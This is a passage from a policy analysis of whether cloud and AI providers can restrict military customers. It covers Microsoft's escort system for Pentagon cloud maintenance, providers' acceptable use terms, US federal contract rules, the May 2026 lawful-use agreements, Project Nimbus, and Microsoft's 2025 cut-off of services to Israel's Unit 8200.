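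A provider can be this precise only when it runs the service itself. If a customer has installed its own model on bare rented servers, the provider has no endpoint to block. Heim and colleagues judged that a provider could not yet single out a particular model on such servers without looking at the customer's code or data. The provider could turn off the servers, but that would also stop anything else running on them.

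Withholding updates or support puts pressure on a customer more slowly. Software that stops receiving updates usually keeps running, but newly discovered security holes stay open. Losing support matters most when something breaks and the customer's own staff can't repair it.

### Maintenance and Microsoft's digital escorts

Routine support can give a provider's engineers deep access to military systems. In July 2025 ProPublica revealed that Microsoft had for nearly a decade used engineers in China to help maintain the Pentagon's cloud, including systems at IL4 and IL5, which hold sensitive but unclassified material. The Pentagon required people handling such data to be US citizens, US nationals or permanent residents. Microsoft worked around this by having "digital escorts", Americans with security clearances, enter the engineers' commands.

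An engineer filed a repair request, and an escort picked it up and met the engineer on a video call. The engineer briefly described the job and sent the commands, which the escort pasted into the government's cloud. The work included updating firewalls, installing fixes and reading logs to find faults. At one contractor, Insight Global, a team of about 50 escorts handled hundreds of these exchanges with engineers in China every month. An advertisement for the job offered pay from $18 an hour and listed technical skills as desirable but not essential.

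Many escorts could not judge what they were pasting. Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the system, said an escort would have "no idea" if a script labelled as a server repair did something malicious. He also said an engineer could disrupt only a limited range of systems. Microsoft replied that its global workers had no direct access to customer data or systems, and that an internal review called Lockbox checked requests for safety. ProPublica identified no attack carried out through an escort.

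The case is stronger evidence of a provider's control over military systems than of its knowledge of what they contain. People who update firewalls and install software can change or break a system without reading any military documents. Erickson also told ProPublica that when the underlying cloud services failed, only the Microsoft staff who worked on them knew how to fix them. If that is right, the Pentagon would struggle to keep those services running for long without Microsoft's engineers, even if it kept the machines.

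The Pentagon knew little about who had this access. John Sherman, its acting chief information officer when it cancelled JEDI, told ProPublica, "I probably should have known about this." Microsoft said it had disclosed the escort system to the government. But a security plan it submitted to the Pentagon, which ProPublica later obtained, did not mention foreign engineers or operations in China.

Microsoft stopped using engineers in China for Pentagon cloud systems that July. In August, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a letter of concern to the company, an outside audit and an investigation into whether the engineers had planted anything in the code. According to ProPublica, the letter was milder than a "cure notice", which can lead to the end of a contract. Hegseth had written in July that foreign engineers from any country should never maintain the department's systems, but the department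 later said it might accept the risk in some cases, depending partly on the engineer's country of origin.

New security requirements in September 2025 took that softer line, allowing foreign engineers to work on Pentagon clouds if they come from "non-adversarial countries", ProPublica reported. Escorts must now understand the technology they are giving access to, and providers must log each session's participants, the engineer's country of origin, and the commands run. The logs should make it harder to interfere with a system unnoticed during an escorted session, but they cannot prevent a harmful command from running.

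Congress added a ban to the defence policy law that President Trump signed in December 2025. ProPublica describes it as covering anyone based in China or another adversarial country, while GovWin's *Cloud Computing Provisions in the FY 2026 NDAA* describes it as covering citizens of such countries. The ban and the new requirements restrict which people the provider may use for maintenance, but the Pentagon still depends on the company's engineers to do it.

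### Three kinds of installation

The table compares what a provider can see and switch off in a public data centre, in a classified region run by its own cleared staff, and in an air-gapped installation on the customer's premises, such as Google Distributed Cloud.

| | Commercial region | Classified region | Air-gapped installation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs it | The provider | Provider staff with security clearances | Google, a partner or the customer |
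| Records the host sees | Identity, billing, services used, traffic, chip activity | Much the same, but only cleared staff see the details | If Google runs it, much the same on site; otherwise mainly what it sold and any requests for help |
| Content the host's software can read | Whatever its own services are processing | Whatever its own services are processing | The software reads content on site, but need not send anything to Google |
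| What the host can stop at once | Accounts, services, AI endpoints, servers | The same, through staff inside the region | If Google runs it, services on site; otherwise nothing remotely |
| What it can withhold over time | Updates and support | Updates and support | Updates, new AI models and support |

The entries for classified regions are partly inference. Provider staff who run a region must be able to manage and disconnect its machines, but they are allowed to share classified details only with people who have the right clearance and need to know them. The executives who would decide whether to cut off a customer may therefore know less about the customer's work than the technicians who run the machines.

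According to Google's data sheet, its air-gapped system is "built to remain disconnected in perpetuity" and customers can run Google's AI models on it. If a partner or the customer operates the system, Google cannot remotely suspend an account or block an endpoint. Google also offers hardware security modules and customer-managed keys for these installations, so the customer can control the keys to its data on its own premises.

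After a dispute, Google could still refuse to supply updates. The installation would keep running the AI models it already had, but the customer would have to get newer ones elsewhere. Outdated models may become a problem for a military sooner than missing security patches, because a disconnected system is harder to attack from outside and AI models improve within months.

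## What contracts let a provider refuse

Even if a provider can switch off a customer, it needs a contractual right to do so. Small customers accept the provider's published terms. Governments can negotiate or impose their own, and the United States and Israel have used theirs to remove much of the freedom that the published terms give a provider.

### What the published policies forbid

All four hyperscalers have an acceptable use policy that covers everything they rent out. Microsoft includes one in its product terms, and its AI code of conduct, last revised in April 2025, adds rules for its AI services. AWS's general policy lists only six bans (AWS, 2021), and its AI policy adds seven (AWS, 2025). Google Cloud applies the same policy to its ordinary services and its AI agents. Oracle puts its policy in its standard cloud agreement (Oracle, 2023), and its AI terms add nothing on surveillance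 or weapons (Oracle, 2025).

| Provider | Surveillance | Weapons | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | AI code bars unlawful surveillance, and ongoing surveillance or persistent tracking of a person without consent | No mention | General policy bars violating others' rights; AI code bars use "in any manner that can inflict harm" |
| AWS | AI policy bars unlawful tracking, monitoring and identification | AI policy bars "a lethal function in a weapon without human authorization or control" | General policy bars encouraging violence or "other serious harm" |
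| Google | Bars any "invasive" purpose | Only the rules for Google Maps mention weapons, and they bar only unlawful use | Bars illegal activity, including violence that can cause death or injury |
| Oracle | Bars violating privacy rights | No mention | Bars causing "damage or injury to any person or property" |

Microsoft's and Oracle's bans on harm would cover almost any weapon if the companies applied them literally. Both companies sell to armed forces, so they evidently don't read them that way. Such broad wording lets a provider choose when to object, but gives customers little idea of what they may do.

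AWS's rule on weapons is much more specific, and it allows a good deal of military work. Software that recommends targets would comply as long as a person authorises each strike. The rule also covers only AWS's AI services, including the other companies' models it offers. A military that installed its own model on bare AWS servers would have to follow only the general policy.

The differences would matter to the unit in the earlier example, which transcribes intercepted phone calls. Microsoft could argue that the unit was conducting ongoing surveillance without consent, which its AI code forbids even where the law allows it. AWS would have to show that the tracking was unlawful or violated somebody's rights, and the unit would probably reply that its country's law permitted the interception. If the unit only stored the recordings and used no AI service, Microsoft would have to rely on its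 general policy, which bars illegal use and violations of rights but does not mention surveillance.

Google used to have a stricter rule on weapons than any of these. Its 2018 AI Principles listed applications it would not pursue, including surveillance that violated international norms and weapons. Google cited these principles when it withdrew from the JEDI competition. It removed the list in February 2025 and now promises human oversight, due diligence and alignment with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

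The removal did not change what customers may do, because the principles were a promise about Google's own conduct. Google Cloud's customer policy (2023) already had today's wording on violence and legal rights. But the removal took away a ban on weapons that critics inside the company could cite. The Intercept's *Documents Contradict Google's Claims About Its Project Nimbus Contract With Israel* reports that in October 2024, before the removal, Google's president of global affairs, Kent Walker, was asked at a staff meeting how the company's work for Israel fitted the principles.

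### Who decides that a customer has broken the rules

The published terms let the provider decide whether a customer has broken the rules. Microsoft may limit access to an AI service if it has "a reasonable basis to believe" that the customer is breaking them, and its code of conduct says violators may lose access at Microsoft's "sole discretion". Microsoft used its terms in September 2025 to cut off an Israeli intelligence unit from some of its services. Oracle can suspend a customer if it believes the customer has violated its policy. AWS may investigate any suspected violation and disable access to the content or resource involved.

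The terms also limit how a provider can suspend a service. Microsoft promises to suspend a service "only to the extent reasonably necessary" and to give reasonable notice unless it thinks it must act at once. Oracle promises to make reasonable efforts, where the technology allows, to suspend only the affected part of a service. It keeps the customer's content available during the suspension, but the customer still has to pay. Before ending the contract for a breach, Oracle must give the customer 30 days to correct it.

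Some terms help a provider find out what a customer is doing. AWS's AI customers agree to explain their intended uses on request. Microsoft may run automated classifiers on its AI services to detect violations. Oracle also monitors its services for violations, but not the software that customers bring. If a customer has accepted the standard terms and answers truthfully, these rights could give the provider knowledge of the use, which is the first condition for leverage.

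A customer with enough bargaining power can negotiate changes to all of these terms. Oracle's AI terms apply "unless expressly stated otherwise" in the customer's order, and the other providers also sign separate agreements with large buyers. The published policies are therefore good evidence of how a provider treats an ordinary business, but much weaker evidence of what it has agreed with a defence ministry.

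### Why a federal supplier usually has to keep working

American agencies generally buy cloud computing as a commercial service. The standard clause for such purchases is 52.212-4 in the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the government's main purchasing rulebook. In its long-standing form, the clause lets the government end a contract at any time for its own convenience, as long as it pays for the work done and the reasonable costs of stopping. The government may also terminate for cause if the supplier fails to perform. The supplier has no right to end the contract for its own convenience.

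A supplier that believes an agency has broken the contract must use the procedure in the Contract Disputes Act of 1978. If a military office used an AWS AI service to fire a weapon without human authorisation, and AWS's AI policy formed part of the contract, AWS would complain to the contracting officer, who manages the contract for the government. If the officer disagreed, AWS could submit a formal claim. On a large claim for money, the officer has 60 days to decide or to set a date for a decision. AWS could then appeal to a board of contract appeals within 90 days or sue in the Court of Federal Claims within 12 months, and such cases can last for years.

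AWS would have to keep the service running, because the FAR clause requires a supplier to "proceed diligently with performance" until the dispute is over. If AWS won, it would usually get money or a ruling on what the contract meant, rather than an order for the military to stop. If it switched off the service during the dispute, the government could terminate the contract for cause and seek compensation. Courts have sometimes excused a supplier that stopped work after a serious breach by the government, such as a failure to pay, but the supplier would learn whether a court agreed only after it had stopped.

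The supplier's own policy may carry little weight even if it is part of the contract. The FAR clause ranks the parts of a contract to determine which one applies when two conflict, and software licences rank below the paragraph on disputes. If a licence lets the supplier suspend service immediately but the disputes paragraph requires it to continue, the supplier has to continue.

Other licence terms have no effect because the FAR makes a term unenforceable if it would commit an agency to cover a supplier's losses without authority from Congress. Microsoft, for example, warns in its product terms that its services are not meant for uses in which a failure could kill or injure someone, and it requires customers who use them that way to pay its costs from any resulting claims. A federal agency generally can't agree to that requirement, although a private customer such as a bank can.

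The General Services Administration's (GSA) 2018 version of the commercial clause explicitly forbids a supplier to revoke or suspend the government's rights on its own initiative, except as the contract allows. A supplier that thinks an agency has broken the licence must pursue a claim and keep performing the contract. GSA also requires both sides to sign any licence change that materially affects the government's rights. AWS tells ordinary customers that it can change its policy by posting a new version online, but under GSA's clause it could not impose a new restriction on an agency that way.

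Under the FAR clause, any change to the terms of a commercial contract needs both sides' written agreement, so the government cannot rewrite them alone. The Pentagon's rules on buying cloud services, before it rewrote them in February 2026, also instructed officials to use commercial terms where these were consistent with federal law and the department's needs, and to attach them to the contract. A provider can therefore negotiate for a limit on use and, if it gets one, the Pentagon cannot remove it without the provider's agreement.

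A provider has the most freedom before it signs. It can decline to bid, as Google did with JEDI, or insist on its own terms and risk losing the sale. Once it has signed, its next natural chance to leave is when the order expires. Even then it may have to wait, because many federal contracts include option periods that the government can use without the provider's consent.

### GSA's attempt to write lawful use into the rules

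In early 2026 GSA drafted a clause that would have settled in advance what AI providers could refuse. Under the draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), contracting officers would insert the clause in every GSA solicitation and contract for AI capabilities. According to the law firm Baker Botts, it would have given the government an "irrevocable" licence to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose". It would also have overridden any conflicting commercial terms.

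An irrevocable licence would have left a supplier with almost nothing to enforce. An agency that used a product for a lawful purpose that the supplier's policy prohibited would not have breached the contract, so the supplier would have had no claim.

The draft also made contractors responsible for their AI suppliers' compliance. Baker Botts gave the example of a 200-person firm that sells document-analysis software to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The firm would have had to certify that its AI supplier complied with the whole clause, even though it had bought access to the model on standard, non-negotiable terms. A model developer or cloud provider might therefore have faced the government's conditions through a small customer without signing a federal contract itself.

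Suppliers objected, and GSA published a narrower version in June. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reported that the new draft pulled back from the lawful-purpose licence. The draft also required the government to give a supplier written notice and a chance to correct a problem before terminating for cause. The clause now focused on protecting government data in large language models. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, GSA meant it for its government-wide contracts, including the Federal Supply Schedule, a catalogue from which agencies order at agreed prices.

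Will (2026) reported in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that GSA issued the clause on 1 October 2026 as a deviation, a change to its purchasing rules that it can make before formal rulemaking. The clause took effect on 19 October with some changes that industry groups had requested, according to Robles (2026) in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*.

The retreat in June suggests that suppliers can win concessions when an agency publishes its terms and invites comments. The Pentagon, however, negotiated its lawful-use terms in private.

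### The agreements of May 2026

In his January 2026 AI strategy, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to put "any lawful use" language into its contracts for AI services within 180 days. On 1 May the War Department announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, AWS and Oracle to put their AI on its IL6 and IL7 networks for "lawful operational use". Oracle (2026) described its agreement as covering "lawful use". The list includes all four hyperscalers, some of which will supply both the AI and the machines it runs on.

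In a contract, the phrase could simply require the customer to obey the law. Every published acceptable use policy already contains a condition like that, so a provider would give up nothing by agreeing to it. The phrase could also be a full lawful-use clause, which overrides those policies. The dispute with Anthropic, which refused to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, suggests that the Pentagon wants the full clause.

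If so, the clause would remove more from some providers' policies than from others. Google's and Oracle's policies mostly forbid things that are illegal or violate somebody's rights, so a clause that permits only lawful use would remove fairly little from them. Microsoft would lose its ban on lawful surveillance without consent. AWS would lose its ban on AI that kills without human authorisation or control, since no American law bars the military from using lethal autonomous weapons, as Warren (2026), a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, pointed out in a July letter to Hegseth.

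The Pentagon's internal directive 3000.09 requires designers of autonomous weapons to let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A supplier that relied on this directive instead of a contractual limit would be relying on a rule that its customer wrote and can change.

Under a lawful-use clause, the military's own lawyers are in practice the first to decide what is lawful, often using classified facts that the provider's executives are not allowed to see. A provider that suspected a violation could ask the contracting officer about it, but would have little evidence to dispute the answer.

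The Pentagon has not published the May agreements, so their scope is unknown. Warren wrote that the department had given Congress no details beyond the "lawful operational use" standard, despite earlier requests. She asked for the full terms, including changes proposed during the negotiations, and for an explanation of any differences among the eight companies' terms. She also asked whether the Pentagon had offered any of them narrower terms that it had not offered Anthropic, and what safeguards it had accepted on domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Another question was whether the contracts allowed surveillance that collects information on people who are not its targets. She set a deadline of 20 July.

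Some of the terms may not yet have been agreed when the Pentagon made its announcement. A spokesperson told Breaking Defense on 1 May that some companies were already on contract while others were still finalising the details. The department also did not say what kind of contract it was using. It often buys new technology through "other transactions", agreements outside the Federal Acquisition Regulation in which the two sides negotiate their own rules on termination and disputes. A company with such an agreement might have more or less freedom to leave than the standard clause allows.

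The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said after the announcement that it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner". Warren cited reports that officials hoped the new deals would push Anthropic to accept their standard. If a company asks for a special limit in its contract, the Pentagon can now turn to several others.

### Project Nimbus

Israel appears to have gone further. In 2021 Google and Amazon won Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to supply cloud computing and AI to the Israeli government, including its military. The contract initially runs for seven years, and Israel can extend it. Most of what is known about its terms comes from Israeli Finance Ministry documents, including a final version of the contract. The Guardian obtained the documents and reported on them with +972 Magazine and Local Call in October 2025.

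According to that account, the contract forbids Google and Amazon from restricting Israel's use of their products, even if Israel violates their terms of service or the companies later change their policies. A company that restricted Israel's use would face legal action and heavy financial penalties. Israeli officials feared that lawsuits abroad, or pressure from employees and shareholders, might lead the companies to withdraw. One document described the danger that they might "decide that a certain customer is causing them damage" and stop serving it.

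The Finance Ministry's analysis of the deal lists only three limits on Israel's use of the services. Israel must not break its own law, infringe copyright or resell the companies' technology. The first limit resembles the Pentagon's lawful-use standard, with the customer's own law as the test. In a government memo, officials expressed satisfaction that the companies had agreed to "subordinate" their own terms to the contract. Their willingness to do so reportedly helped them beat Microsoft.

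Some of the evidence was public before the leak. The Intercept found a 63-page overview of the contract on the Israeli government's procurement website. According to the overview, only the "Adjusted Terms of Service" apply to the cloud services, and the government may use any service in the suppliers' catalogue. Another document, on software that other companies sell through the Nimbus marketplace, rules out restrictions "of any kind, including 'permitted use' rules". The ministry told The Intercept that the adjusted terms were confidential.

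In December 2020, before Google won its contract with the Israeli government, one of its lawyers warned executives that they would have to accept "a non negotiable contract on terms favourable to the government". The Intercept, which obtained his email, reported that he also said Israel could change the contract unilaterally and that Google would have almost no ability to sue it for damages. A US agency has neither advantage under the ordinary commercial clause, because both sides must agree to changes and the supplier has a way to bring claims.

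Google disputes this account. It told reporters in 2024 that the ministries using Nimbus "agree to comply with our Terms of Service and Acceptable Use Policy". Walker told staff the contract was for Google's public cloud and was not designed for classified military information. After the 2025 leak, a spokesperson said the company had been clear about the terms governing Nimbus and that "nothing has changed".

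Google's statements and the documents may both be accurate in a narrow sense. The adjusted terms could be Google's own terms, including its acceptable use policy, from which Israel has removed the right to suspend service. Google would then be right that its policy applies, but could do nothing if Israel ignored it. The company has declined to explain how the adjusted terms differ from the public ones or which of Israel's demands it accepted, so its denials do little to undermine the specific wording in the documents.

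The contract also covers foreign court orders that require Google or Amazon to hand over Israeli data. Such orders often forbid the provider to tell its customer. According to The Wire, the company must then alert Israel in code by paying it within 24 hours of handing over the data. The amount in shekels is the telephone dialling code of the country that issued the order, followed by enough zeros to make four digits. An American order (+1) would mean 1,000 shekels, and an Italian one (+39) 3,900 shekels. If a company concluded that the order barred it from revealing even the country, it would pay 100,000 shekels, about $30,000.

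Israeli officials acknowledged in the documents that their demands "might collide" with American law, in which case the companies would have to break either the contract or the law. Former US prosecutors called the arrangement highly unusual, while several other experts thought it might comply with the letter of the law. Amazon said it had no processes for getting around its confidentiality obligations on binding orders, and Google said any suggestion of its involvement in illegal activity was false and "absurd". Neither answered questions about whether it had used the code. Israel's Finance Ministry said it was baseless to suggest that Israel compelled companies to break the law, but confirmed that both were "bound by stringent contractual obligations that safeguard Israel's vital interests".

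A contract cannot physically stop a provider from switching off its machines, so Google or Amazon could still cut Israel off and accept the consequences. The lost sales would be small. If the two companies shared the $1.2 billion equally over seven years, each would receive about $86 million a year, or 0.2% of Google's cloud revenue in 2024. The penalties are harder to assess because the reports give no amounts. Other governments might also hesitate to buy from a company that had broken such an explicit promise.

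### Ranking the three

The published policies give a provider by far the most room to refuse. Microsoft, for example, can suspend a customer it reasonably believes has broken the rules, and the customer has to dispute the suspension afterwards.

Under American federal contracts, a provider must argue its case before it can stop service, and it must keep serving the customer during the dispute. It can still enforce a limit on use that it negotiated into the contract, but the process is slow and the remedy is probably money. It can also decline new work.

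Project Nimbus gives providers the least freedom to refuse, if the leaked documents are accurate. A company that suspends service because Israel violated its policies breaches the contract, even though the violation itself does not.

The May agreements could belong in either of the last two places. If they override the companies' own policies, an American provider that objected to a lawful use could not claim a breach of contract, much like Google and Amazon in Israel. Its main remaining contractual option would be to decline the next agreement.

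## Microsoft's cut-off of an Israeli intelligence unit

Microsoft lost the Nimbus competition to Google and Amazon, so it never accepted that contract's ban on restricting Israel's use of the provider's products. It kept selling cloud computing to Israel's defence ministry under its ordinary terms, and in September 2025 it used those terms to disable some of the services that supported a large surveillance archive. Israel Hayom's *Microsoft cuts Unit 8200 off its cloud and AI services* (2025) called this the first time since the fighting in Gaza began that an American technology company had cut off services to the Israeli military.

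### The archive on Azure

In November 2021 Yossi Sariel, then the commander of Unit 8200, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, at the company's headquarters. Sariel wanted to keep recordings of Palestinians' phone calls in bulk. +972 Magazine, which investigated the project with The Guardian and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call, reported that the unit's own servers could store the calls of tens of thousands of people it had marked as suspects, and that from 2022 the unit could store the calls of millions on Azure. Several people in the unit described the goal as "a million calls an hour".

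The reporters relied on leaked Microsoft documents and interviews with 11 people from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence. The documents are the stronger evidence, and they mostly concern the business relationship. According to them, the two sides were in daily contact in early 2022 as engineers built a separate area of Azure for the unit. In 2023 Microsoft expected the partnership to bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years.

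The documents also indicate that by July 2025 Microsoft was storing 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data in the Netherlands, and smaller amounts in Ireland and Israel. About 200 million hours of audio would fit in 11,500 terabytes. But dozens of Israeli army units had bought cloud services from Microsoft, and the documents do not show how much of the data belonged to Unit 8200.

Accounts of what the archive contained and how the unit used it come mainly from unnamed intelligence officers. Three said the unit had used it to plan airstrikes in Gaza and that it often served as a basis for arrests in the West Bank. Several sources said the archive had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks.

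Microsoft disputed much of this. It said that Nadella attended the 2021 meeting for only ten minutes, that the unit wanted to test Azure's security, and that the company had never known of any surveillance of civilians. After publication, the Israeli military denied that Microsoft had ever worked with it on storing or processing data. That denial is hard to believe because Microsoft had already confirmed selling Azure cloud services to the defence ministry.

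Sariel pressed on despite a 2022 warning from Israel's Justice Ministry that French and German laws on human rights in companies' supply chains could lead to orders restricting cloud services to Israel. The ministry also warned that the Netherlands was preparing a similar law.

### A clean review, then a hurried transfer

Microsoft first reviewed its work for the Israeli military after press reports and complaints from employees. The company and an outside firm interviewed dozens of employees and examined documents. In May 2025, Microsoft said they had found no evidence that anyone had used Azure or Microsoft's AI to target or harm people in Gaza, or that Israel's Ministry of Defense had broken the company's terms (Microsoft, 2025).

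Microsoft said in the same statement that it could not see how customers used its software on their own machines or what happened in the government cloud that other providers ran for the ministry. Neither limit explains why the review missed the archive, because that data was in Microsoft's own data centres.

The Guardian and its partners published their investigation on 6 August 2025. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a human rights group, alleged that the ministry began moving the surveillance files from Europe to Israel the next day. Its complaint went to Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which oversees Microsoft's compliance with European privacy law, and included screenshots from Microsoft whistleblowers. According to The Irish Times' *Complaint filed against Microsoft Ireland alleging it facilitated mass processing* (2025), the screenshots purport to show that Microsoft helped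 by raising the ministry's storage quotas, which limit how much data an account can send or receive at once.

Such limits could matter a great deal for an archive of this size. Ynet's *Microsoft cuts IDF access to cloud system over surveillance program, report says* put the data at the Dutch centre at up to 8,000 terabytes. Moving all of it in eight days, for example, would require an average speed of about 93 gigabits per second. If the allegation is right, Microsoft could have slowed the transfer considerably just by leaving the quotas unchanged.

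Microsoft acknowledged to The Irish Times that the customer had chosen to transfer its data in August. It said that customers own their data and that the transfer "in no way impeded" the company's investigation. Microsoft's help with the transfer remains an allegation.

On 15 August Microsoft announced a second review, by the law firm Covington & Burling with technical help from a consulting firm. The Irish council objected that Microsoft had by then let the evidence leave Europe. The move made little difference to Microsoft's own inquiry, because the company refused on privacy grounds to open the customer's files wherever they were. It could matter much more to a European regulator, which might have tried to seize or audit the files.

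### What Microsoft found and what it disabled

Covington's review drew on financial statements, internal documents, emails, messages and other business records. On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had found evidence supporting "elements" of The Guardian's reporting. According to Smith's *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, the evidence included information about the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and its use of AI services.

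This finding is narrower than many news reports suggested. AP's *Microsoft reduces Israel's access to cloud and AI products* (2025), for instance, reported that the review had found that Microsoft's products were helping to carry out mass surveillance of Palestinians. Smith did not state this in his notice. Microsoft and Covington could tell that the ministry was renting a lot of storage and using AI, but nobody at either firm had listened to a recording, so they could not confirm from the files whose voices were on them.

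Microsoft did not need that much proof to act, because its AI terms let it limit access if it reasonably believes that a customer is breaking them. It also gave the ministry a chance to show that its use was allowed, according to Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, published in June 2026. The summary mentions no evidence that changed Microsoft's mind.

Microsoft then disabled "specified" subscriptions, including certain cloud storage and AI services. It has not published a list of what it disabled. Smith referred only to a unit within the defence ministry, which the press identified as Unit 8200. Fabian's *IDF blocked from some Microsoft services after storing surveillance data* cites a report in The Guardian that Microsoft had told Israeli officials of the violation the week before.

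Most of Microsoft's relationship with the ministry continued. According to the June 2026 summary, Microsoft still supplies it with software, professional services, Azure cloud services and AI services, including language translation. Microsoft also still helps defend Israel against cyberattacks. Amnesty International noted that the continuing supplies included products for security and military purposes. Nothing published shows whether any unit still uses the translation service on intercepted calls.

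### What the unit lost

Israeli officials said the cut-off did no damage. Unnamed military officials told Fabian that the unit had backed up its data beforehand and lost no information. A senior defence source told The Jerusalem Post that military operations had not been harmed, and the newspaper added that the army could intercept communications on its own long before Microsoft helped it. All Israel News' *IDF says it preempted Microsoft ban on Intelligence unit’s cloud access* quoted the defence ministry as saying it had acted "to ensure there would be no harm".

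These officials had an obvious reason to play down any loss, and the military's earlier denial that it worked with Microsoft on data storage makes their account harder to trust. But Microsoft told The Irish Times that its investigation had ultimately led to the customer storing the data with another provider, so the unit appears to have kept its archive.

Microsoft did not name the new provider. Sources cited by Ynet said the data might be moving to AWS, but neither Amazon nor the Israeli military answered requests for comment. A move to AWS is plausible because the ministry could already buy from Amazon under Nimbus, but it is unconfirmed.

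Losing the AI tools may have hurt the unit more than losing the storage. Israel Hayom reported that the unit had lost access to Microsoft's large-scale data processing, including tools for analysing intelligence. It said that moving to another cloud would take time and technical effort, and that the analysis used to prepare strikes in Gaza might become less efficient for a while. It cited unnamed analysts who thought the change was unlikely to paralyse the unit's intelligence gathering. Nobody has published figures that would show how large the disruption was, such as the number of calls the unit transcribed before and after the cut-off.

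### Departures, new rules and another complaint

Microsoft kept investigating its Israeli business after the cut-off. In May 2026 it announced that Alon Haimovich, the head of Microsoft Israel, would leave after four years. Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* linked his departure to an investigation into whether the Israeli office had been open with headquarters about how the ministry used Microsoft's systems. According to Globes, the company was also examining other military units, and several governance managers had left. Microsoft France temporarily took over the Israeli office. In August, according to Globes' *Microsoft appoints Nati Amsterdam Israel general manager* (2026), Microsoft appointed Nati Amsterdam, who had run Nvidia's Israeli business for a decade, as the new head.

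Microsoft announced Haimovich's departure but declined to comment on the reasons Globes gave, which came from unnamed sources. Ynet's *Microsoft changes its human rights policy following review of IDF’s use* also relies on unnamed sources for its claim that the inquiry had looked at employees' conflicting loyalties to the company and the military. Several people who managed projects with Unit 8200 had reportedly served in it or were still reservists there.

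The June summary mentions none of this, as The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* (2026) pointed out. Covington had finished its work by then, and its factual findings had not changed since September. Microsoft announced changes in five areas:

- stricter human rights checks before it signs contracts for national security work
- a review of how it oversees employees' security clearances in certain countries outside the United States
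- periodic reviews of its acceptable use and national security policies, and of how they apply when a project or a political situation changes
- more guidance for employees on what the policies allow and when to raise a question with others in the company
- a channel called Trusted Technology Review, where employees can report concerns anonymously.

Most of these measures would help Microsoft learn about a troubling project from its own staff. The review of clearances may help in cases where an employee with an Israeli clearance knows what a project is for but is forbidden to tell executives abroad. The summary contains no promise of new monitoring of what customers run, and Microsoft still refuses to look at their content in this type of investigation. A team could therefore still leave headquarters uninformed by staying quiet.

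Globes also reported that Microsoft's contract with the defence ministry was due for renewal at the end of 2026, and that both sides wanted to continue on a smaller scale. The newspaper estimated that military computing units had recently moved a significant part of their cloud infrastructure to Amazon and Google, leaving Microsoft mainly with simpler products such as office software. As of early December 2026, neither side appears to have announced a renewal.

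On 7 December two campaign groups, Eko and The Rights Forum, asked the Dutch data protection authority to investigate Microsoft. Their complaint concerns a different system from the call archive, an Israeli app called Al Munasseq that Palestinians must use to request permits to work, seek medical care, pray or visit family. According to the groups' joint statement, quoted in Anadolu's *Rights groups accuse Microsoft of facilitating Israeli ‘apartheid’ via military permit app*, Microsoft's servers in Middenmeer, in the Netherlands, handle monitoring, security and authentication for the app.

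The groups rely on internal records from a Microsoft whistleblower. Amnesty International's Security Lab examined the records and confirmed that important functions of the app run on Microsoft's Dutch cloud services, according to Joop's *Israëlische apartheids-app voor Palestijnen draait op Nederlandse Microsoft-servers*. Permit holders must take a selfie with their phone's location switched on to prove that they have returned to the West Bank. Microsoft told Politico that it would look into the allegations and that, for data protection reasons, it does not monitor customers' activities, according to a summary by the Turkish outlet Yakın Doğu Haber.

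If the complaint is accurate, Microsoft continued to host one system for tracking Palestinians after withdrawing services from another. Microsoft has not yet said publicly whether the app breaks its ban on mass surveillance.

The Irish commission was still assessing the earlier complaint when AFP reported on it in *Microsoft faces complaint in EU over Israeli surveillance data* (2025). European law allows fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide annual revenue. For Microsoft, which had revenue of $281.7 billion in 2025, the maximum would be about $11 billion, many times what it expected to earn from Unit 8200.

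### How the case meets the five conditions

Microsoft's main weakness was that it knew too little about how its services were being used. Its first review cleared the ministry, and it reopened the question only after journalists published specific allegations. Smith acknowledged that The Guardian had sources outside Microsoft with information the company could not get without breaking its privacy commitments. Once Microsoft knew what to look for, it found support for part of the story in its ordinary business records. Employees in Israel may have known much more all along, in which case the failure was due as much to how the company was organised as to what its technology let it see.

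Microsoft's right to refuse was unusually strong. The company described its relationship with the ministry as a standard commercial one under its published terms. Evidence of AI use probably strengthened its right to refuse, because it meant Microsoft's stricter AI code applied. Under the Nimbus contract, Google and Amazon reportedly have no such right.

Microsoft could also disable specific subscriptions without disrupting the ministry's email, office software or cyber defence. But a provider has little control over data the customer has already copied elsewhere. Microsoft waited for its review to produce evidence before it acted, which was fair to the customer, and the ministry used that time to move its files.

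Replacing Microsoft proved fairly easy, at least for storage. Seven weeks passed between The Guardian's report and the cut-off, and the data was already leaving in August. An archive is mostly files that a customer can copy, unlike the US Navy systems, whose software would need years of redevelopment before it could move. Israel also had contracts with two rival hyperscalers, which had promised to build data centres in the country. The unit might have managed without another cloud provider. One source told +972 Magazine that buying servers would have cost significantly less than moving the data to Microsoft, although Sariel had turned to Azure because he thought military servers alone could not hold all the data.

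Microsoft could afford to lose the business that Israel seems so far to have given its competitors in response. If the Unit 8200 partnership had been worth $500 million over five years, for instance, it would have brought in $100 million a year, or about 0.13% of Azure's annual revenue. Israel also still needed Windows and Office, which limited how far the ministry could retaliate without hurting itself. The Pentagon could do far more damage to a hyperscaler than Israel could.

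### A kill switch with limited effect

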